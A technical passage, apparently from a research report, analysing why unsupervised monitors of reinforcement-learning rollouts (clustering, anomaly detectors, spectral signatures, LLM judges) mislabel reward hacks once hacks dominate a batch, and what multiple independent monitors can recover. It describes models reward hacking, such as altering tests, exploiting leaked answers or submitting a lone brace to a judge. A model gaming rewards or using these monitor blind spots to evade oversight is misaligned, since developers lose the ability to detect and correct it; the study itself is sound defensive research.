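Five rollouts are too few to determine a cloud in 1,024 dimensions. Even if we knew which five rollouts were honest, their average would typically miss the true centre by σ√(1024/5), or about 14σ. Fingerprints probably vary mainly in far fewer directions, but even with only 20 the error would be 2σ. Small groups also cause a problem for EM, because the likelihood grows without limit as the spread of a Gaussian centred on a single point shrinks towards zero. EM may therefore fit a whole component to one odd rollout unless the user sets a minimum spread.

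More data would help, but at h = 0.98, collecting 80 honest rollouts takes about 4,000 in total, or nearly 16 batches. If training continues during collection, the model's behaviour may change a great deal. In the maths run, the share of hacks rose from about 27% to 92% in ten steps. A developer can avoid this by pausing training and sampling all 4,000 rollouts from one checkpoint, though this requires extra computation.

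Larger samples don't help if the majority itself contains several kinds of hack. Suppose the hacks form two equally common kinds whose centres are a distance E apart. Ignoring the spread within each kind, splitting the hacks lowers the scatter by about hE²/4, while separating them from the honest rollouts lowers it by h(1 − h)D². The honest rollouts become the second group only if

D > E / (2√(1 − h))

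When 98% of rollouts are hacks (h = 0.98), K-means with two clusters separates the honest rollouts only if they are more than 3.5 times as far from the average hack as the two kinds of hack are from each other. Fitting a mixture model with two components favours a similar split, because one component for each kind of hack describes 98% of the data well.

Wang, Pham and colleagues think something like this happened on AR-LSAT. When they plotted the fingerprints in two dimensions, there were roughly two clusters at step 10 and three at step 25. They blame the third cluster for the fall in GRIFT's F1 from 0.83 to 0.77 between those steps. The plots used t-SNE, which can distort the sizes of clusters and the distances between them, so they are weak evidence about the true structure. The fall is also small compared with the collapse on maths.

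Allowing more groups helped little in the one comparison they report. At step 10 on maths, K-means scored 0.75 with two groups, 0.72 with three and 0.63 with four, while a Gaussian mixture with four components scored 0.76. They concluded that the choice of method made little difference and kept K-means for simplicity. However, hacks made up only about 27% of rewarded rollouts at that step, so the mixture's free weights had little to correct, and the comparison doesn't show how a mixture would have done at step 20.

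### The smaller cluster as the suspect

GRIFT inspects examples before it names its groups, but an older defence against tampered training data can name them by size alone. In a backdoor attack, someone adds poisoned examples to a training set so that a trigger makes the finished model misbehave. An attacker might put a sticker on images of stop signs and label them as speed limits. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) took all the training examples with a given label, recorded the activations of the network's last hidden layer for each, compressed them and ran K-means with two groups.

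In their tests on handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews, more than 99% of the poisoned examples landed in a different cluster from the legitimate ones. Clean data split into two clusters of roughly equal size. They therefore proposed treating an unusually small cluster as poisoned, assuming that the attacker can't poison more than half of the data.

This rule reverses its labels on training rollouts once hacks are the majority, as any rule based on cluster size does. It also fails at an even split, because the clusters are the same size and the batch looks clean. Chen and colleagues also proposed retraining the network without the suspicious cluster and checking how it classifies the excluded examples, which doesn't depend on cluster size. A network trained without the stickered images should classify them as stop signs. Rollouts have no obvious equivalent of that correct label,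 and retraining a language model for each check would take a lot of compute.

*Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) later tested three attacks with very small poisoned groups, and activation clustering failed against all of them. In most settings, the smaller cluster was at least ten times as large as the number of poisoned examples, and usually less than 5% of it was poisoned. The symmetry of the K-means formula predicts this result for rare misbehaviour, but group size may not be the only cause, because a stealthy attack may also reduce the distance between poisoned and clean examples.

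*Jigsaw Puzzle* (2022) found the opposite error in a malware detector. The attackers had poisoned 0.1% of the harmless programs and none of the malware. The standard implementation treats a class as poisoned if one cluster contains less than 35% of it, and by that rule the entire malware class was suspect. Clean data can evidently split unevenly too, so cluster sizes are unreliable even when most of the data is clean.

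### Does imbalance explain GRIFT's failure?

The K-means argument shows that imbalance alone could have broken GRIFT, but we can't tell whether it did, because no GRIFT experiment varied the hack share while keeping the checkpoint fixed. Training also changed the model between steps 15 and 20, which may have changed both the hacking and non-hacking rollouts and moved their gradients closer together.

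A small experiment could separate these explanations. One of the paper's comparisons uses 325 honest rollouts and 69 hacks from step 10 of the maths run. Keeping all 69 hacks and drawing six honest rollouts at random would give a 92% hack share without changing the model. If GRIFT failed on repeated draws like this, imbalance would be enough to explain the collapse. If it still worked, something else must have changed by step 20.

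F1 may also have fallen partly because it depends on the share of rollouts that are hacks. With honest rollouts as the positive class, a monitor that correctly classifies 75% of honest rollouts and 75% of hacks scores 0.78 when 60% of rollouts are honest and 0.32 when 8% are. The higher share of hacks could therefore explain most of a fall from 0.76 to 0.16, with a smaller part due to the monitor classifying rollouts less accurately. Even so, 0.16 is close to chance.

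The make-up of the clusters fits the researchers' account poorly. At step 20, the swapped-answer test showed that 47% of the rollouts in the "honest" cluster were really honest, compared with 4.5% in the "hacking" cluster. These figures varied little across four random starts of K-means. The paper doesn't give the sizes of the clusters, but if 8% of all rollouts were honest, the sizes follow from

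0.47p + 0.045(1 − p) = 0.08

where p is the share of rollouts in the "honest" cluster. The solution is p = 0.08, so K-means split the rollouts about 8 to 92. That is nowhere near a balanced division, and it matches the true proportions.

The same figures imply that the "honest" cluster contained about half of the honest rollouts. The F1 would then be 0.48 for honest rollouts and 0.95 for hacks. Neither matches the reported 0.16, which a nearly random, even split would produce. The reported F1 and the cluster figures therefore can't describe the same grouping of the same rollouts at a 92% hack share. They may come from different samples, but the paper doesn't say so.

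K-means also seems to have worked under moderate imbalance on programming problems. At step 300, 56% of the rollouts in the "honest" cluster were honest, compared with 9.3% in the "hacking" cluster. Since 81% of all rollouts were hacks, these figures imply that the "honest" cluster held about 21% of the rollouts, again close to the true honest share of 19%. GRIFT's F1 on these problems was around 0.80.

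The sample sizes in the paper's comparison of response lengths add to the confusion. For AR-LSAT at step 5, the comparison used 226 hacks and 32 honest rollouts, a hack share of 88%, yet GRIFT's F1 at that step was 0.83. That is a very good score on such an unbalanced sample if honest rollouts were the positive class, but if hacks were, flagging every rollout would have scored higher, at 0.93. In the maths samples, the share of hacks falls from 29% at step 5 to 18% at step 10, although hacking was spreading during the run. The researchers say the imbalance comes from how they built the dataset, so these samples may not be the ones on which they measured F1.

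Li and Cao suggest a check that a developer could run without labels. If repeated runs of K-means reach nearly the same scatter but divide the points very differently, the groups are probably not reliable. Passing the check is weaker evidence that the groups are right, because in the example with round clouds 3σ apart, every run on a large sample should find nearly the same boundary, and that boundary would still be in the wrong place.

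### How much does late failure matter?

Wang, Pham and colleagues reply that detection matters less once hacking dominates, because hacking usually emerges gradually and early detection leaves time to intervene. To support this, they tried to repair a model by stopping the maths run at step 10, sampling new responses to the training problems and keeping those with correct final answers. They then used GRIFT to select a subset that looked honest and fine-tuned the model on it. For comparison, they selected other subsets at random and with the effort score.

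True accuracy is the percentage of test problems that the model still solves when the leaked answer is wrong. AR-LSAT has no leaked answers, so its column shows ordinary test accuracy.

| Training | Maths, true accuracy | Programming, true accuracy | AR-LSAT, test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 5.7% | 16.2% | 44.3% |
| Early checkpoint, no fine-tuning | 30.5% | 19.6% | 45.6% |
| Fine-tuned on a random selection | 32.0% | 15.9% | 48.3% |
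| Fine-tuned on the effort score's selection | 35.0% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| Fine-tuned on GRIFT's selection | 37.1% | 23.3% | 53.5% |
| Trained without the loophole | 48.4% | 36.5% | – |

On maths, most of GRIFT's improvement from 5.7% to 37.1% comes from stopping early. The checkpoint from step 10 scored 30.5%, and fine-tuning on randomly chosen correct answers raised this to 32.0%. GRIFT's selection accounts for the last 5.1 points, or about 22 of the 440 test problems. Its lead over the effort score is about nine problems, which could easily be chance.

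GRIFT's contribution is clearer on programming problems, where both of the other selections left the model worse than the starting checkpoint. The swapped-answer test also provides direct evidence that GRIFT chose better maths data. In GRIFT's subset, 88% of responses passed, compared with 71% in the subset chosen by effort score. About 73% of the starting checkpoint's correct test answers were honest, so the effort score may not have improved on the unfiltered data.

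These results support the claim that GRIFT is useful early, but they also show that much depends on choosing the right moment to stop. The researchers took their checkpoints from before hacking dominated, which they could do because they had planted the loophole and could measure the hack share. A developer without that knowledge could easily stop too late.

A late warning that the whole run has gone wrong doesn't require clustering. At h = 0.92, a random sample of 16 rollouts contains about 15 hacks, and a capable reader should notice. However, the language model that labelled GRIFT's clusters was not very reliable. At step 20, it classified 31% of the examples from the "hacking" cluster as honest, although only 4.5% of the whole cluster was. It still ranked the two clusters correctly, because it classified 55% of the examples from the other cluster as honest.

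Sorting individual rollouts is harder late in a run, but a developer who wants to repair the model from its current state would need to do it. According to the researchers' figures, more than half of the rollouts in GRIFT's "honest" cluster at step 20 were hacks, so fine-tuning on that cluster would partly reinforce the behaviour it was meant to remove. If the developer has saved earlier checkpoints, it makes more sense to go back to one and run GRIFT there.

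## When do anomaly detectors start flagging the honest rollouts?

Anomaly detectors tend to flag honest rollouts once hacks become the more typical behaviour in the data they learn from. If the two kinds of rollout are equally varied, this happens when hacks make up more than half of the batch, but it can happen at a much smaller share if the hacks closely resemble each other. An anomaly detector can separate the two kinds perfectly and still label them the wrong way round, whereas k-means fails on lopsided batches mainly by mixing them together.

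### How detectors learn what is normal

Density detectors give high anomaly scores to points in sparse areas. One-class detectors draw a boundary, such as a sphere, around most of the data and flag whatever falls outside it. An isolation forest cuts the data at random places and counts how many cuts it takes to separate each point from the others. Points in sparse areas need fewer cuts, so they get higher scores.

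Other detectors train a neural network on a task such as compressing and reconstructing each example, then flag the examples with large errors. The network has no labels showing which examples are normal, but it learns the common ones best because they dominate its updates. *Fascinating Supervisory Signals and Where to Find Them* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) estimates this effect for a simplified network with random starting weights. Each group's influence, measured by its squared gradient, grows with the square of its size. With 2% anomalies, normal examples have about 2,400 times as much influence as anomalies. By the same formula, at a hack share of 92% the hacks would have about 130 times as much influence as the honest rollouts, and the network would learn to model hacking.

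Many detectors set their threshold with a "contamination" parameter like scikit-learn's. At a setting of 0.1, the detector flags the 10% of training examples with the highest anomaly scores. *Fixing Bias in Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Lipschitz Discriminators* (Tong, Wolf and Krishnaswamy, 2019) says that existing methods only accept values below 0.5. So if 92% of rollouts are hacks, even a detector that ranked every hack above every honest rollout could flag at most 54% of the hacks.

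If the ranking has reversed, changing the setting doesn't help. In a batch of 1,000 rollouts with 920 hacks, a setting of 0.1 would flag all 80 honest rollouts and 20 hacks. Raising the setting would flag more hacks, but the honest rollouts would still rank as the most anomalous.

Giving a detector the wrong anomaly rate can be fairly harmless if it still ranks examples well. Masakuna, Nkashama and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Inaccurate Contamination Ratio on Robust Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, deliberately gave three detectors the wrong rate on six datasets. They expected accuracy to peak at the true rate. It did for all three detectors on credit-card fraud and for the isolation forest on one set of network data, but in most other cases the wrong rate did no harm or even improved accuracy. One possible reason is that their test sets were about half anomalies. Setting the rate too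 high causes more false alarms, but the extra anomalies caught can easily outweigh them when anomalies are that common. This was a short preliminary study, and it varied the rate set in the detectors, which is a different problem from having mostly anomalies in the data.

### A worked example

Suppose a monitor gives scores near 10 to honest rollouts and near 20 to hacks, but the developer doesn't know which value goes with which behaviour. A common outlier rule flags any score more than three median absolute deviations (MADs) from the median. The MAD is the median distance between the scores and their median. The table shows the results of this rule for three batches of ten rollouts. The AUROC column shows how well distance from the median ranks hacks above honest rollouts.

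| Honest scores | Hack scores | Median | MAD | Flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 9.5, 10, 10, 10.5, 11 | 19.5, 20, 20, 20.5 | 10.75 | 1.5 | All 4 hacks | 1 |
| 9, 9.5, 10, 10.5, 11 | 19, 19.5, 20, 20.5, 21 | 15 | 5 | Nothing | 0.5 |
| 9.5, 10, 10, 10.5 | 19, 19.5, 20, 20, 20.5, 21 | 19.25 | 1.5 | All 4 honest rollouts | 0 |

The rule works perfectly when 40% of the rollouts are hacks, does no better than chance at 50%, and gets every rollout wrong at 60%. An AUROC of 0 means the distances still completely separate hacks from honest rollouts, but in the wrong order. Reversing the ranking would fix this, but the developer would need to know that hacks made up more than half of the batch.

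Hacks score near 20 in every batch, so a monitor that treated high scores as suspicious would have an AUROC of 1 throughout. Only the anomaly detector's reference point moves. If the scores of hacks and honest rollouts overlapped more, the detector's AUROC would fall below 0.5 less abruptly.

### Why the ranking can reverse before half

The median rule reverses at half because the median depends only on how many scores lie on each side of it. Density detectors also depend on how tightly each group is packed. Write g and b for the probability densities of honest rollouts and hacks. If the two kinds occupy separate regions, the mixture equation gives a density of (1 − h)g around an honest rollout and hb around a hack. The hack looks more normal when

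hb > (1 − h)g

For round Gaussian clouds in d dimensions, the typical density is proportional to 1/σ^d, where σ is the cloud's spread. The ranking therefore reverses when

h/(1 − h) = (σ_B/σ_G)^d

where σ_B is the spread of the hacks and σ_G that of the honest rollouts. With equal spreads, this gives h = 0.5. If the hacks are half as spread out in five dimensions, they are 32 times as densely packed, and the ranking reverses at a hack share of only 3%. If they are twice as spread out, it reverses at 97%. A real detector would show less extreme results, because it blurs fine detail and needs a fair number of hacks to register a cluster. But in a run where the model repeats one trick, as in the Countdown experiments, a density detector could plausibly fail long before hacks are the majority.

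Tong and colleagues saw a similar effect in health records from 1.3 million clinic visits by patients with HIV. The anomalies were visits with very high creatinine, a sign of kidney trouble. Several neural detectors performed much worse when anomalies were added to make up just 0.3% of the training data. The researchers attribute this drop to the patients with high creatinine all being in a similar state.

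Anomalies can also look normal because they are simple. In the same paper, an autoencoder (a network that learns to compress and reconstruct its input) trained on handwritten digits ranked an all-black image as more normal than about 93% of genuine digits, because a blank image is very easy to reconstruct. Some hacks are similarly simple, such as the single opening brace that a language-model judge accepted as an answer.

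Not every detector should reverse. The local outlier factor (LOF) compares the density around a point with the density around its nearest neighbours. If 80 honest rollouts form their own cluster and LOF uses 20 neighbours, it compares each honest rollout with other honest ones. Honest and misbehaving rollouts then both look normal, and the AUROC should drift towards 0.5.

### The limit of one half

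Statisticians measure an estimate's resistance to bad data by its breakdown point. Werner's *Robust Statistics meets elicitability* (2024) explains Donoho and Huber's 1983 version, which is the smallest fraction of bad observations that can distort the estimate without limit. A single bad observation can move an average any distance, but half of the observations must be bad to do the same to the median. *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) notes that one half is the best possible breakdown point for equivariant estimators. An estimate of a typical score is equivariant if it shifts with the data, so that adding 5 to every score adds 5 to the estimate.

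A small example, adapted from *Breakdown and groups* (Davies and Gather, 2005), is enough for the proof. It uses six numbers: 1.5, 1.8, 1.3, 1.5 + λ, 1.8 + λ and 1.3 + λ, where λ is very large.

1. They could come from a sample centred near 1.5, in which someone added λ to the last three numbers. An estimator that can withstand half of the data being bad must stay near 1.5.
2. They could also come from a sample centred near 1.5 + λ, in which someone subtracted λ from the first three. The same estimator must now stay near 1.5 + λ, because it moves with the data.
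3. No single estimate can be near both values when λ is large enough, so no such estimator exists.

In *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, Rousseeuw (2005) traces the bound to a 1982 paper by Donoho and notes that some estimators reach it. He also gives a stricter bound for estimators of a data cloud's shape. A detector needs such an estimator if it measures distance differently in different directions. If the estimated shape must change consistently with any stretching or rotation of the data, the estimator's breakdown point is at most (n − k + 1)/2, rounded down and divided by n, for n points in k dimensions. With 256 rollouts and 100 measurements per rollout, the limit is only about 30%.

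Treating outliers more aggressively doesn't raise the limit. In *Finite Sample Breakdown of M- and P-Estimators*, Huber (1984) showed that a standard family of estimators that cap the influence of distant points has a breakdown point of exactly one half. Estimators that reduce the influence of very distant points to zero generally break down below one half, according to *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination* (2025). Their estimate can settle on a dense group of bad points and ignore the good ones.

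These results concern errors that can grow without limit, but a smaller error can also make a monitor fail. In the worked example, the median moved only from 10.75 to 19.25, yet this reversed every flag.

The bound also has exceptions. Davies and Gather point out that knowing the range in which the true value lies can raise the breakdown point to 1. A developer who knew that honest scores never exceed 15 could ignore a cluster at 20, however large. They add that structure in the data can sometimes reveal a small good subset. If 1% of points lie very close to a straight line and the other 99% are noise, it may be possible to find the line. The limit of one half therefore applies to methods that rely only on what is typical.

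### Spectral signatures

A defence against poisoned training data called spectral signatures reverses for the same reason. Like activation clustering, it examines a network's internal activations for all training examples with the same label. The method works as follows:

1. Subtract the average activation from every example's activations.
2. Find the direction in which the results vary most.
3. Score each example by its squared distance from the average along that direction.
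4. Remove the highest-scoring examples, usually 1.5 times as many as the assumed maximum number of poisoned ones, and retrain the network.

This works if the direction of greatest variation runs from the clean examples to the poisoned ones. If it does, and the centres of the two groups are a distance D apart, then with a poisoned fraction h the overall average lies hD from the clean centre and (1 − h)D from the poisoned centre. An example's score is its squared distance from the overall average along this direction, so ignoring the spread within each group, clean examples score h²D² and poisoned ones (1 − h)²D². At h = 0.1, poisoned examples score 81 times as high as clean ones. The scores are equal at h = 0.5, and at h = 0.92 clean examples score about 130 times as high as poisoned ones.

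This would make filtering a batch of rollouts harmful. If 92% of rollouts are hacks and the developer assumes at most 5% are, the method removes the 7.5% with the highest scores. Nearly all of these would be honest, so removing them would raise the share of hacks from 92% to about 99.5%.

### What contamination experiments have tested

Contamination studies typically stop at 20%, partly because the standard datasets contain few anomalies. *An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination* cites figures for 57 datasets, which had a median anomaly rate of 5%. Nearly 70% of them had rates below 10%.

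Nkashama, Masakuna and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning for Network Anomaly Detection under Data Contamination*, tested six neural detectors on network traffic, with attacks making up 0% to 12% of the training data. They kept the mix of attacks and normal traffic in the test set constant, so changes in F1 reflect changes in the detector. But they used labelled test data to choose the best threshold for each detector, so a monitor without labels would probably do worse.

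Han, Yu and colleagues (2020) tested more contamination in *SIGL*. They built an autoencoder that detects malicious software installers and replaced up to 25% of its training data with malware.

| Source | Detector and data | Contamination | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues | Isolation forest, handwritten digits | 0% to 10% | AUROC | 0.85 to 0.82 |
| Tong and colleagues | One-class support vector machine, handwritten digits | 0% to 10% | AUROC | 0.95 to 0.79 |
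| Tong and colleagues | LOF, handwritten digits | 0% to 10% | AUROC | 0.97 to 0.71 |
| Nkashama and colleagues | DAGMM, older network data | 0% to 12% | F1 | 0.94 to 0.41 |
| Nkashama and colleagues | NeuTraLAD, newer network data | 0% to 12% | F1 | 0.62 to 0.25 |
| Han and colleagues | SIGL, software installers | Up to 25% | AUROC | Mostly above 0.90 |

The isolation forest started lower than the other two detectors on digits but lost very little. DAGMM, which fits a Gaussian mixture to compressed data, lost more than half of its F1. Nkashama and colleagues explain that the attacks pull the estimated density towards themselves, leaving normal traffic in regions where the model estimates low density. This is an early stage of the process that reverses a density detector's ranking.

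They also modified an autoencoder so that it packs the compressed data around a centre it learns during training. On the older network data, its F1 fell only from 0.95 to 0.93 at 12% contamination. However, the centre represents normal traffic only because most of the data are normal. If most were attacks, the centre would presumably settle among them.

None of these experiments uses more than 25% anomalies, so they don't show how the detectors behave when anomalies are the majority. A method that works well at 25% could still flag the honest rollouts instead at 55%, as the median rule does.

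Some detectors do worse than chance with only 10% contamination. In Patra and Ben Taieb's paper on evidence-based adjustment, the image detector PatchCore had an AUROC of 0.27 on pictures of industrial defects. LOF had an AUROC of 0.15 on one set of handwritten digits and 0.22 on the "cover" dataset. These scores alone don't prove that contamination caused the reversal, because some of the detectors might have done badly on clean data too.

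The test design probably explains PatchCore's result. PatchCore stores features of its training images and gives a high score to any image unlike all of them. The researchers added anomalies to the training data but also kept them in the test set. These anomalies had exact copies in storage, so they looked perfectly normal, while new normal images differed at least slightly from everything stored. A within-batch monitor has the same problem, since it always judges the rollouts it learned from.

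### Correcting a contaminated detector

Patra and Ben Taieb's method, EPHAD, leaves the contaminated detector as it is and adds evidence from another source:

corrected normality score = original normality score + T(x)/β

T(x) is higher for examples that are normal according to the other source, and β controls how much this evidence counts. For images, the evidence came from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, which compared each image with descriptions of normal and defective objects. EPHAD doesn't require an estimate of the contamination rate.

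With this evidence, PatchCore's AUROC on the industrial images rose from 0.27 to 0.63. CLIP alone scored 0.74, so a developer would have done better to use CLIP without the detector. For many other combinations, the corrected detector beat both the original and CLIP. LOF's AUROC on handwritten digits improved less, from 0.15 to 0.38. The evidence there came from running LOF on the test data, a method that scored only 0.47 by itself. That method also depends on what is common in the test data, so it would be a poor safeguard in a batch that is mostly hacks.

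Patra and Ben Taieb tested contamination rates up to 15%, but their formula shows roughly how high a rate the correction could handle. If the original score is the logarithm of the estimated density, and hacks and honest rollouts are equally tightly packed, a hack share of h gives hacks an advantage of ln(h/(1 − h)), which the evidence must outweigh. The CLIP evidence lies between 0 and 1 and is divided by β, which is 0.5 by default, so even perfect evidence can contribute a difference of at most 2. That is enough up to a hack share of 88%. At 92%, the advantage is 2.44, and β would have to be below 0.41.

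### Language-model judges in mixed groups

One experiment, in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026), varied the share of reward hacks up to a large majority. The paper introduced the TRACE benchmark, which contains 517 coding trajectories, 249 of them honest. Each trajectory is a whole conversation between a user and a coding assistant, averaging about 26 turns. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the trajectories, and three software engineers checked them. The hacks cover 54 categories, from altering tests to exploiting leaked information.

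The researchers gave language models groups of 1, 5 or 10 trajectories and asked which contained hacks. They set the honest fraction of the groups to 25%, 50% or 90%. They scored detection by averaging the F1 for hacks and the F1 for honest trajectories. A separate matching score measured whether a model that detected a hack also described its category correctly.

Models detected hacks better when they saw several trajectories together. The best model, GPT-5.2, had a detection score of 45% on single trajectories and 63% in groups. Claude Opus 4.5 raised no false alarms on single trajectories but missed most hacks, and its score rose by 34 percentage points in groups of ten. Matching scores also improved, but it is unclear by how much, because the paper reports GPT-5.2's single-trajectory score as 61% in one place and all the models' scores as between 35% and 41% in another.

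All the models' matching scores fell as hacks became more common and were lowest when only 25% of trajectories were honest. Deshpande and colleagues conclude that honest examples help a model see what is distinctive about a hack. At that setting, a group of five trajectories contains only about one honest trajectory for comparison.

This is evidence that judges get worse in groups dominated by hacks, but not that their verdicts reverse. The matching score covers only hacks the model has already detected, so it can't show whether the model has begun to flag honest trajectories instead. Across the benchmark, only 3.5% of honest trajectories were wrongly flagged by all three of the best models, although the paper doesn't break this figure down by honest fraction. There is also less reason to expect a reversal from a language model than from the median rule, because only the language model has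 prior information about what cheating looks like.

The benchmark also differs from a training batch because its trajectories cover many separate coding tasks, whereas training often produces several attempts at the same problem. If seven of eight attempts use the same trick, a judge might mistake it for the expected solution, which this experiment doesn't test.

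## Can unlabelled rollouts alone show which group is misbehaving?

Unlabelled rollouts can sometimes show that a batch contains two kinds of behaviour and how common each is, but they can't show which kind is hacking. For every batch with 90% hacks, there is a possible batch with 10% hacks that would produce exactly the same data. A developer needs outside information or an assumption to tell which one they have. They could assume that hacks are rare, or that most of their monitors beat chance, which can be true however common hacks are.

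### Why the labels can be swapped

A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it uniquely. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009) explain in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* that to study identifiability, we assume we know the distribution of the observations exactly, with no sampling error, and check whether we could recover the quantities that produced it. If we couldn't, collecting more data of the same kind won't help.

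For unlabelled rollouts, the distribution we could know exactly is Q = (1 − h)G + hB. Now rename everything: let h′ = 1 − h, G′ = B and B′ = G. Then

(1 − h′)G′ + h′B′ = hB + (1 − h)G = Q

The data are the same, but the honest rollouts and the hacks have swapped roles. Any method that uses only samples from Q must give the same answer in both cases, so it mislabels the rollouts in one of them. Statisticians call this label swapping or label switching.

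The rule that the smaller group is the bad one breaks the tie by always picking the version in which h is below one half. That version is wrong once h rises above one half, and nothing in the data shows when this happens.

Moya and colleagues prove a version of this for monitors that have access to much more than a cloud of points, including every prompt, response and reward from the run, as well as the model's parameters and gradients. They assume that the scorer accepts all correct responses, so only the accepted ones are in doubt. If we divided the accepted responses into correct ones and hacks in any way, then reversed every label, training would run identically because it depends on the reward and not on true correctness. The monitor would therefore give the same verdict on a response under both labellings, and would be wrong under one of them. By a similar argument, no monitor limited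 to this information can distinguish a run with hacks from one in which every accepted response is correct.

In the digit-replacement experiment, 97.2% of the trained model's responses to test prompts were hacks and 2.2% were correct. The training record would have been the same if those figures had been reversed.

However, anyone who reads the rule table in that task can check a response and see which figure is which. Moya and colleagues accept this. Their proof rules out a guarantee that holds for every notion of correctness compatible with the scorer, and knowledge of the task can eliminate most of those notions. A language model that reads rollouts may therefore succeed because, unlike k-means, it has some idea of what the task requires.

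### Existence, size and identity

The table shows which of three separate questions unlimited unlabelled data could answer under different assumptions: whether a batch contains two groups, how large they are, and which one consists of hacks.

| Assumption | Are there two groups? | How large are they? | Which one is hacking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None about G or B | No | No | No |
| Honest rollouts and hacks each follow a Gaussian | Yes | Yes | No |
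| Three measurements are independent within each group | Yes | Yes | No |
| The same, and most of the measurements beat chance | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Without further assumptions, unlabelled rollouts don't determine even the share of hacks, h. Suppose that 90% of rollouts are hacks, and we move a third of the hacks into the "honest" group. That group now makes up 40% of the batch, and the mixture equation still holds, with h = 0.6 and a G that consists mostly of hacks. The equation also holds if G and B both equal Q, in which case there is only one kind of behaviour and h can take any value.

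*Estimating the class prior and posterior from noisy positives and unlabeled data* (Jain, White and Radivojac, 2016) shows that this ambiguity can remain even with a second sample that is richer in one of the two kinds because, as before, either part may contain some of the other. The paper removes the ambiguity by choosing the two parts to be as different as possible, which is closely related to the irreducibility condition used with trusted samples.

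Assuming a particular shape for G and B helps much more. Teicher (1963) proved in *Identifiability of Finite Mixtures* that finite mixtures of normal distributions are identifiable, meaning that no two sets of weights, centres and spreads produce the same distribution of data. *Identifiability of finite mixtures of elliptical distributions* extends such results to other families in several dimensions, including the multivariate t distribution, which makes extreme values more likely than a normal distribution does.

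Suppose a monitor's scores come from two Gaussians, one centred around 10 and the other around 20, and 90% of rollouts belong to the second. Enough unlabelled data would reveal those proportions, but not whether the 90% are hacks or honest rollouts, because the distribution of scores is the same either way.

The estimated group sizes also depend on assuming the right shape for each group's score distribution. If honest scores are skewed, perhaps because a few solutions are very long, a two-component Gaussian mixture may use both components to fit the honest rollouts. The result would then show two groups in a batch that contains no hacks.

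### Three independent monitors

Another approach uses several monitors and makes no assumption about shapes. It requires the monitors' flags to be conditionally independent, meaning that among hacks, whether one monitor flags a rollout is unrelated to whether the others do, and likewise among honest rollouts. The flags will still be correlated across the whole batch, because all the monitors respond to the difference between hacks and honest rollouts, and the method works backwards from that correlation.

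The idea comes from medicine, where the true diagnosis is often unavailable. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates from the observers' answers alone. In one of their examples, five anaesthetists rated the same patients' fitness for surgery. The EM algorithm alternates between estimating each patient's true state and estimating the anaesthetists' error rates.

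*Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988) explains why at least three observers are needed. Each monitor has an unknown true positive rate t and an unknown false positive rate f, and the hack share is one more unknown. With one monitor, there are therefore three unknowns, but the data give only one number, the fraction of rollouts flagged. With two monitors, there are five unknowns and three numbers. With three, there are seven of each, because the frequencies of the eight possible flag patterns must add up to one.

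Allman and colleagues prove that the solution is unique in this case, apart from the swap and some exceptional values. Having as many numbers as unknowns wouldn't guarantee that on its own. Their proof uses Joseph Kruskal's theorem about three-way tables, and it also covers monitors that give continuous scores, whatever the shape of the scores' distribution. Two such monitors aren't enough, because Hall and Zhou found, as Allman and colleagues report, that a continuum of solutions fits the same data.

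When there are more than two groups, having more measured numbers than unknowns doesn't guarantee a unique solution. With three groups, such as honest rollouts and two kinds of hack, four yes-or-no monitors supply 15 numbers for 14 unknowns, but infinitely many solutions fit. Five monitors are enough, according to Allman and colleagues' general formula.

If every rollout is a hack, the monitors' flags are uncorrelated, because the correlation comes from having a mix of hacks and honest rollouts. The same happens if every rollout is honest, so the method can't distinguish a run that hacking has taken over completely from one with no hacking. Its estimates also become less reliable as a run approaches either extreme.

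### Ninety per cent or ten per cent?

Suppose that 90% of 1,000 rollouts are hacks and that three independent monitors each classify 80% of hacks and 80% of honest rollouts correctly. All three will flag a given hack with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and a given honest rollout with probability 0.2³ = 0.008. Now suppose that only 10% are hacks and that each monitor classifies only 20% of each group correctly. The table gives the expected numbers.

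| Monitors that flag the rollout | 90% hacks, 80% accuracy | 10% hacks, 20% accuracy | Total in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2 hacks, 51.2 honest | 51.2 hacks, 7.2 honest | 58.4 |
| One | 86.4 hacks, 38.4 honest | 38.4 hacks, 86.4 honest | 124.8 |
| Two | 345.6 hacks, 9.6 honest | 9.6 hacks, 345.6 honest | 355.2 |
| All three | 460.8 hacks, 0.8 honest | 0.8 hacks, 460.8 honest | 461.6 |

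A developer sees only the last column. A rollout that all three monitors flag is almost certainly a hack in the first case and almost certainly honest in the second.

Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, give a formula that shows where the ambiguity enters. For each rollout, record a 1 for a flag and a 0 otherwise, and subtract each monitor's average. Let C₁₂ be the average product of the results for monitors 1 and 2 (their covariance), define C₁₃ and C₂₃ in the same way, and let T be the average product for all three. Then compute

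α = T / √(C₁₂C₁₃C₂₃)

If the monitors beat chance, the hack share is

h = ½(1 − α/√(4 + α²))

In the example, all three covariances are 0.0324 and T is about −0.0156, so α is −2.67 and h is 0.9. If the monitors are worse than chance, α must have the opposite sign, and h is 0.1. The covariances are the same in both cases because reversing two monitors doesn't change their product.

A monitor is better than chance if it flags a larger fraction of hacks than of honest rollouts, or t > f. This is a weak requirement. A monitor that catches 30% of hacks and wrongly flags 10% of honest rollouts meets it, even though at h = 0.9 it classifies only 36% of the batch correctly. Jaffe and colleagues require only that more than half of the monitors be better than chance. Monitors that are worse than chance have negative covariances with those that are better, so the covariances split the monitors into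 two groups, and the larger group is assumed to be better than chance. This is still a majority rule, but it counts monitors instead of rollouts, so a rising hack share doesn't by itself make it fail.

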